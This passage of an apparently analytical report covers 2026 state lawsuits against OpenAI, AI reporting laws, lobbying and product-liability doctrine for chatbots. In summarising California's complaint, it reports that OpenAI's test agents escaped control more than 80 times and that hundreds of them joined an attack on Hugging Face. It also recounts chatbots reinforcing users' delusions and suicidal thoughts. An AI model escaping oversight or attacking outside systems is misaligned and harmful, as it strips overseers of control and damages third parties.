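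The complaint's 128 footnotes mostly cite news stories, studies, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's own website. The judge who ruled against Meta in New Mexico could quote the company's internal presentations, but Florida will probably get such evidence only if its case survives long enough for a court to order OpenAI to produce it. The state does have one important record, the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting. Prosecutors reviewed them and then opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General. Prosecutors will not review the conversations of most people who get bad advice from a chatbot.

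Florida is asking a court to order OpenAI to warn users of the risks and to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. It is also seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If the court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200m, a little under two days of OpenAI's revenue.

### The suits of October and November

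Republicans brought seven of the eight state suits filed against OpenAI on October 14, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The seven came from Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and the eighth came from Arizona. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised, especially to parents, safety that it did not deliver. They borrowed much of this approach from the cases against Meta, which had agreed in August to pay billions of dollars. Each state sued in its own court, so nine courts, including Florida's, are due to consider many of the same claims.

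Arkansas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The pause makes more sense as a response to the states' claims over agents that escaped during tests than to the claim that OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little.

OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted rules that "apply to the entire AI industry". The Associated Press noted that every incident in the October complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). The states answered that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the charity Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. A court can still penalize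 OpenAI for what it did before August. But a state that wants to change the product has to investigate the new version, which OpenAI may also replace before the trial.

California's suit is mostly about external costs. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, and in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. He wants civil penalties and an order to stop such experiments.

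According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

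In October, OpenAI said its review had found nothing close to the July attack. That could be true even if the company lost control 80 times, because the other incidents may have been minor. Without the details, nobody outside the company can tell how serious they were.

Pusateri's complaint also has some merit. If a state sues the company that admits to 80 incidents, its rivals have a reason to count fewer. A law requiring every developer to report incidents weakens that incentive, since a company that keeps no count would be breaking the law.

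### Making developers report first

Three laws require the largest developers to supply some of this evidence without waiting for a subpoena.

| Law | What developers must supply | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1m per violation |
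| New York, from January 2027 | A public safety framework | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Technical documents, test results and a summary of training data | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is greater |

At OpenAI's third-quarter pace, a $1m fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.2bn.

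The American laws deal mainly with catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. A wrong notice period falls far below that threshold, and a single suicide linked to a chatbot probably wouldn't meet it either. So the new reporting duties cover hardly any of the harms at issue in most of the state suits.

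From July 2027, a California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. This figure is hard to interpret, because a count of zero could mean either that no users were suicidal or that the chatbot missed all who were.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. Under the code of practice that many developers signed, the first report on a death is due within ten days. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. GPT-4o would have had until then too, but OpenAI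 retired it almost 18 months earlier.

The EU has delayed other parts of the law. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. After companies complained that the technical standards were not ready, the EU postponed most of the rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, but it gives deployers in sensitive fields more time to produce evidence.

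The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to open the inquiry into AI companions mentioned in Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's maker and xAI, to explain how they test their chatbots, measure harm to children and earn money from engagement. The inquiry is much better suited to the ordinary harms of chatbots than California's law on catastrophic risks, but it is a slow method. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the report on companions would appear in mid-2029.

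A duty to report every possible case of harm would fail. If OpenAI had to report the 0.07% of its 1.2 billion weekly users who may show signs of psychosis or mania, it would send 840,000 reports a week, and no agency could read them. Regulators would learn more from the rate of such cases, measured the same way before and after each new model's release, and from a random sample of conversations with the names removed. The developer would still measure the rate, so someone else would have to check its method.

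Some useful measures need no new agency. Meyer suggests that OpenAI should have told everyone who used the withdrawn GPT-4o update which responses came from it. A café owner who got a glowing review of a bad business plan would then have known to ask again. OpenAI would have to send that notice itself, because only it knows who received the answers.

### Staff, budgets and who pays for tests

The FTC asked Congress for about $384m and 1,100 staff for 2026, down from roughly 1,300 staff two years before. OpenAI takes in that much money in about three and a half days. The FTC can spend only part of its budget on AI, because it also has to police mergers, scams and false advertising in every other industry. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on the most powerful models.

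States' teams are smaller still. California's complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta. Florida's lists the state's own lawyers and three from a private firm, Keller Postman. Private firms often take such cases for a share of the award, which lets a state sue a rich company without first raising the money. But this also favors cases that could end in a very large payment, so a firm has little reason to spend a year establishing how often chatbots get tenancy law wrong.

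AI developers often pay the testers who evaluate their models, which gives the testers a reason not to upset their clients. Britain's AI Security Institute avoids this conflict by testing models at public expense, on about £66m a year, but taxpayers then bear a cost of the developers' business. A government could instead collect a levy from developers and choose the testers itself. Based on annualized third-quarter revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise about $108m a year from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, more than the British institute's budget.

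### Lobbying and elections

Developers also try to influence the rules that officials will enforce. OpenAI spent seven times as much on lobbying Congress in 2024 as in 2023, and for the first time hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California, according to The Markup (2025). The federal total was still only about $1.8m. Such spending can be a bargain, because if a rule would cost a company $100m, lobbying that has a 5% chance of stopping it is worth $5m.

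Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125m by the end of 2025. It supports one national policy instead of separate state laws, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's reporting law. Meta planned to spend $65m through its own groups, mostly on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safety rules.

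Not all developers oppose regulation, and lobbying isn't proof of bad faith. Developers know things about their products that legislators need to hear, and some proposed rules would do little good. But a tenant who paid for a hotel because of a chatbot's mistake has no one lobbying for him, and may not know that he would benefit from it.

### Fifty sets of rules

Developers' best argument against state laws is that a chatbot is the same product in every state. If one state requires a company to check each user's identity document and another forbids it to keep copies, the company has to build two systems or leave one state. A small state could also set the rules for the whole country, although nobody outside it voted for its legislature.

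The argument is weaker for reporting. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can meet both deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours. Most of the extra cost comes from differences in forms and definitions, which the states could agree to standardize. The nine lawsuits over ChatGPT are a better example of waste, since nine judges may have to rule on the same evidence and could reach different conclusions.

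Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. A House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. A Senate draft in September went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached a vote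 of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In mid-November, Barmann reported that a comprehensive bill had still not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to limit what states do. The Justice Department and xAI have both gone to court against Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). State officials of both parties have resisted, and in late 2025 the California Attorney General and 35 others, including those of Idaho, Kansas and Tennessee, signed a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but with no national rule in place, a ban would leave a gap in regulation. GPT-4o was retired 21 months after its launch, so a model could be released and withdrawn within a three-year freeze on state laws.

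Costly rules can also protect the companies they are meant to control. If complying with a reporting law costs $5m a year, that is 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50m. The law might therefore drive out a competitor that would have offered users something safer. This makes it unclear why OpenAI and Anthropic support a federal bill. They may want safer AI, relief from state laws, or a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford.

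California deals with this by applying its heaviest duties only to companies that have more than $500m in annual revenue and have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. For a company at that revenue threshold, the same $5m would be 1% of revenue, which is bearable. But the rule also exempts a small company whose companion app is popular with lonely teenagers, and a state would know even less about that app than Florida knew about ChatGPT.

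## How liability law could return costs to developers

Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator to act. If claimants win often enough, the developer bears more of the cost of the harm its product does. This raises λ in the safety formula, so the developer spends more on prevention. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. The claimants rely mostly on rules that courts developed for cars, drugs and newspapers, which fit physical injuries much better than errors such as a wrong notice period.

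### What a claimant must prove

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused her loss | Showing what reasonable care required, and that the duty covered her |
| Strict product liability | A product had a defect, which injured her or damaged her property | An answer may not be a product, and a wrong answer may not be a defect |
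| Defamation | The developer was at fault in giving someone else a false statement of fact about her, which harmed her reputation | The reader may have known that chatbots make things up |

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and he spends a week in hospital. To win a negligence claim, he has to show that a careful developer would have prevented the answer, perhaps by testing its model on questions about doses. Under strict liability, he doesn't have to show carelessness, but he still has to prove a defect. American courts often decide that by asking whether the developer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, so both claims may need much the same evidence.

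The tenant with the hotel bill has a weaker case because he lost only money. American courts generally reject strict liability claims for purely financial losses. They allow negligence claims for such losses only in limited circumstances, such as when an accountant prepares figures for a particular lender. The developer never dealt with the tenant and did not know he existed, so the tenant's claim would probably fail even if everyone agreed the chatbot was wrong.

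### Whether an answer is a product

In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. It held that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains history, but someone who has it calculate a dose is using it as a tool, as a pilot uses a chart.

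The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it.

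That distinction helps a parent who complains that an app didn't check a child's age. It helps the landlord much less, because a false statement about notice periods looks like an expression. She could argue instead that the defect was in the training, which taught the model to guess when it should have abstained. This argument is reasonable, but a judge would have to accept that the way a model chooses its words is part of the app's design, and Conway's ruling doesn't go that far.

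### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provides, so a service that helps create the information loses the protection. De Chiara and colleagues describe the law on hallucinations as unclear, because a model learns from text that other people put online, but its developer's programming and training produce the false statement. The point about the developer's role seems stronger, because if ChatGPT invents an embezzlement charge, the victim has no other author to sue. OpenAI would have a better defense if ChatGPT had quoted the charge word for word from a blog.

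In *Garcia*, Character Technologies based its early defense on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so Stan's report that courts had already rejected Section 230 for chatbots overstates that case. Claimants can avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's features, as in the social media cases that *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026).

The free-speech defense may prove more durable. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point. If a novelist isn't liable when a reader copies a suicide in her book, a court needs some reason to treat a chatbot differently. One possible reason is that the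 chatbot replies to a particular person who has just said he wants to die. A missing age check also wouldn't count as speech, even if the model's output did.

OpenAI has raised the same free speech defense in a lawsuit brought by a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

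### Defects, causes and warnings

One way to prove a defect is to show that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in April 2025, argue this about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A single mistake isn't enough, because nobody expects a chatbot to be right every time. Another way is to identify a safer design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this is hard because engineers usually cannot trace an answer to a particular piece of programming, so the claimant can't point to the part that OpenAI should have built differently.

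A claimant who can compare whole designs may not need to find the faulty part. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

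Test results can also help prove what caused a loss. A claimant normally has to show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented her loss. In one example, checking whether two answers agreed cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about 68%. Because that is more than half, a user could argue that the check would probably have stopped the answer that harmed her, if the court thought the model should have had it.

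Suppose the check had removed only 40% of the errors. No user could win on that figure alone, and the developer would pay nothing, although leaving out the check caused 40% of the losses. At 68%, every user could win, and the developer would pay for all the losses, including the 32% that the check would not have prevented. A court could avoid both results by awarding each user 40% of her loss in the first case and 68% in the second. Some American states do something similar for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery.

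Causation is also harder to prove when the harm involves a person's own choice, because courts have often treated suicide or a deliberate crime as the act of the person who committed it, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the university gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that the chatbot had repeatedly told him to seek help. His parents cite the same conversations to argue that OpenAI should have seen the danger.

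The tenant never saw OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and that warning may not be enough for a specific danger the company knew about, such as a tendency to agree with delusions. Courts also generally expect a manufacturer to remove a serious hazard, not just warn about it, when it can do so at low cost.

### Whether the professional or the developer should pay

When a doctor harms a patient by following a chatbot's advice, a court could hold either the doctor or the developer liable. De Chiara and colleagues model this choice. A doctor can choose a safe treatment or a riskier one that pays her more, such as surgery, and asks an AI whether the surgery will be harmless. The AI's information is reliable with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), in which case its answer is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. It is therefore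 right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

With ρ = 0.8, the AI is right 90% of the time. Suppose surgery would harm 300 of 1,000 patients. The AI correctly approves surgery for 630 of the other 700 and wrongly approves it for 30 of the 300. A patient whose surgery the AI approves still has a 30 in 660 chance of harm, or about 4.5%.

The doctor can check whether the AI hallucinated. In one of the model's examples, with its figures read as thousands of dollars, she gains $4,000 from each operation. A harmful operation costs the patient $20,000 and costs her $4,000 in lost reputation. Each check costs $200 and has an 80% chance of catching a hallucination. If she checks all 660 approvals, she avoids 24 of the 30 harmful operations. She also cancels 56 operations that would have gone well, because the AI hallucinated in those cases too and was right only by luck.

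| Effect of checking, per 1,000 patients | Doctor liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| Losses she avoids on 24 harmful operations | $576,000 | $96,000 |
| Gains she gives up on 80 canceled operations | −$320,000 | −$320,000 |
| Cost of 660 checks | −$132,000 | −$132,000 |
| Net result for her | $124,000 | −$356,000 |

A doctor who is liable for harm to a patient will check an AI system's output when the overall benefit to everyone outweighs the effort, and not otherwise. If the developer has to compensate the patient instead, the doctor has too little at stake to check.

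By contrast, the developer has more incentive to improve accuracy when it is liable. Raising ρ by one percentage point prevents 1.5 harmful operations per 1,000 patients if nobody checks, which saves $30,000 in compensation. A liable developer will pay for improvements that cost less than that. If the doctor is liable, the developer saves nothing, and it can't charge her more for accuracy she can't see.

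Which rule is better depends on how good AI is to begin with. Using the model's example of what accuracy costs to improve, the total gain to everyone per patient is:

| Reliability before the developer invests (ρ) | AI is right | Doctor liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | $1,120 | $987 |
| 0.8 | 90% | $2,044 | $2,189 |

With the weaker AI, the doctor's checks are worth more than the accuracy the developer would add. The better liability rule changes at a ρ of about 0.65. Above 0.89, hallucinations are so rare that even a liable doctor won't spend $200 on each check, so making her liable produces neither checks nor a more accurate AI.

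A compromise would make the doctor liable unless she had checked, and the developer liable if she had. But she might then check only to protect herself, and she would have to prove in court that she had done so. The model also supports leaving liability with the doctor if she can see the AI's true accuracy. She would then pay more for a more accurate AI, and holding her liable would give everyone the right incentives. Reliable public tests could therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve accuracy that lawsuits would.

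These figures depend on invented costs, so they don't show the accuracy at which a real court should change its rule. The model also assumes that the doctor knows how often the AI fails on average. Many users don't, and the landlord who thinks her chatbot is wrong 4% of the time won't check at the right moments even if she is liable. Hundreds of lawyers have cited invented cases even though they are liable for what they file. Developer liability therefore looks better than it does in the model, at least for consumers.

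### What courts have decided so far

| Case | What has happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Early ruling for the family, then a settlement | Dismissed after the settlement, with no finding of liability |
| Raine and the coordinated California cases | Allegations and procedural orders | Liability undecided |
| A Florida pastor's claim over medical advice | Allegations | No reported ruling |
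| Walters v. OpenAI | Ruling for OpenAI in 2025 | Decided without a trial |

Conway's ruling in *Garcia* decided which claims could proceed, not whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability against Character Technologies, its founders and Google, but dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She kept Google in the case partly because its employees had raised concerns in 2021 about people reading too much into a model's words. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she could not consider how Google later responded to those concerns.

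The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court papers did not disclose the terms, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported. A settlement can compensate a family, but other developers can't tell how much the same mistake would cost them because the amount is secret. The settlement also means that no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning.

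The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists among them the Raine case and that of Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

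Coordination saves the families from proving the same facts 12 times, but it doesn't settle who is right. According to Bernard and Hendrix, four more people filed suits in October that their lawyers expect to join the group. One suit concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

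Some claimants never used the chatbot they blame. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing OpenAI because her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people were plotting against him. His estate is suing too. In April 2026 a federal judge, ruling only on procedure, refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit just because a similar one was under way in state court, Courthouse News reported.

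The same month, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her won an interim order. The judge told OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She got evidence that regulators have struggled to obtain, but only because she already knew he used ChatGPT.

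The clearest medical claim comes from a Florida pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Unlike the tenant, he has a physical injury, but he will still have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

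Developers have done better against defamation claims. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that Riehl had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the statement, and that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss.

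The ruling makes sense on those facts, because a false statement that fooled nobody did little harm. Letting a disclaimer rule out defamation would be a poor general rule, because many people believe chatbots despite the disclaimer. A business that can show that customers left after reading a false AI summary would have a much stronger claim. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025, which also set no precedent.

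Some private suits would not return money to the people who lost it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that attacked outside computer systems. As its title indicates, the groups want a court order rather than compensation.

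### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and requires every member state to impose strict liability for defective products. Software counts as a product, including AI used over the internet. *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, cites the directive as one reason to expect that product liability will dominate the next wave of AI lawsuits.

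The directive makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

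Suppose a French patient follows a chatbot's advice on doses and suffers kidney damage. In the United States, she might spend years trying to find out how the developer trained the model. Under the directive, she could present the conversation and a doctor's report, and ask for the developer's tests on similar questions. If the developer didn't provide them, she could rely on a presumption that the chatbot was defective. The developer couldn't use its contract to cap its liability to her at $100.

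She would still have to persuade the court that she was suing over software and not just information. Under the directive's introduction, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court heard the case of a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the paper had meant minutes. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information. The patient can reply that the software produced the answer for her, whereas the printed newspaper only carried a journalist's advice.

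The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, damage to property used only for work, or breaches of privacy by themselves. So the tenant cannot use it to recover his hotel bill, and a client whose lawyer cited an invented case cannot use it to recover the resulting financial losses. Both would need a claim under national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

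A developer can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. The defense should rarely apply to hallucinations, because every developer knows about them. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them, but developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most models in use.

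In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of the excluded losses. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using AI had caused a loss, and would have covered a broader range of harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after member states failed to agree, so Europeans with purely financial losses still depend on the national rules of the 27 member states.

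### Bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products, settling a question that Judge Conway answered only in part. It would also let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would do nearly the opposite for AI that professionals use. It would protect developers from many suits over a model's errors if they had published its specifications and known limits, leaving the doctor or lawyer responsible. In the economic model by De Chiara and colleagues, this rule could work well if the published information let doctors judge the AI's accuracy. Publishing only the developer's most flattering test results would not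 be enough.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. California has already made a narrower change. Since January 2026, a company sued there over harm from AI has not been able to argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

### Whether liability would change what developers do

The best argument against strict liability is that developers earn only a small part of the value their products create. Suppose a free answer to a health question is worth $2 to the average user and earns the developer 1 cent from advertising. Suppose also that one answer in 100,000 causes $50,000 of harm, which averages 50 cents an answer. The service is worth having, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 49 cents on each answer, so it would charge for health questions or stop answering them.

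Lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the US market in the early 1980s, and in 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate injured children without proof of fault. A tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents pays for the fund. A similar fund could quickly compensate people harmed by chatbots. But funding it with a flat tax on every answer wouldn't reward developers whose answers were more accurate.

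Liability could also make chatbots too cautious, because people can sue over a bad answer but hardly ever over a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and its answers persuade 20 of them to go to hospital in time but wrongly reassure two. If the chatbot refused to answer, the developer would avoid two possible lawsuits and would not have to pay for the harm to the 20 people who stayed at home. A negligence rule reduces this problem if judges can tell how much testing is enough, because a developer that tests enough is not liable for the mistakes that remain.

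Lawsuits seem to influence developers before anyone wins. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the next month. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

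Payouts may still arrive too late and be too small. Sewell Setzer's family waited almost two years after his death for a settlement, and the Raines have waited 20 months without a trial. If OpenAI lost 20 cases and paid $10m in each, the $200m total would be less than two days of its revenue.

Ordinary mistakes would cost the developer far less. Suppose a wrong notice period costs 10,000 tenants $1,500 each, or $15m in total. Even if the law allowed their claims, perhaps one tenant in 100 would sue, and half of those would win. The developer would pay $75,000, which makes λ 0.5%. In the earlier example, a developer with that share would spend about $7m on safety instead of $100m.

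A court could make up for the missing claims by multiplying the damages by 200. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but only for conduct much worse than an honest mistake, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $750,000 in total, so λ would be 5% and it would spend about $22m on safety. Class actions would raise λ more, because they can include tenants who never thought of suing, but someone first has to find out which tenants received the wrong notice.
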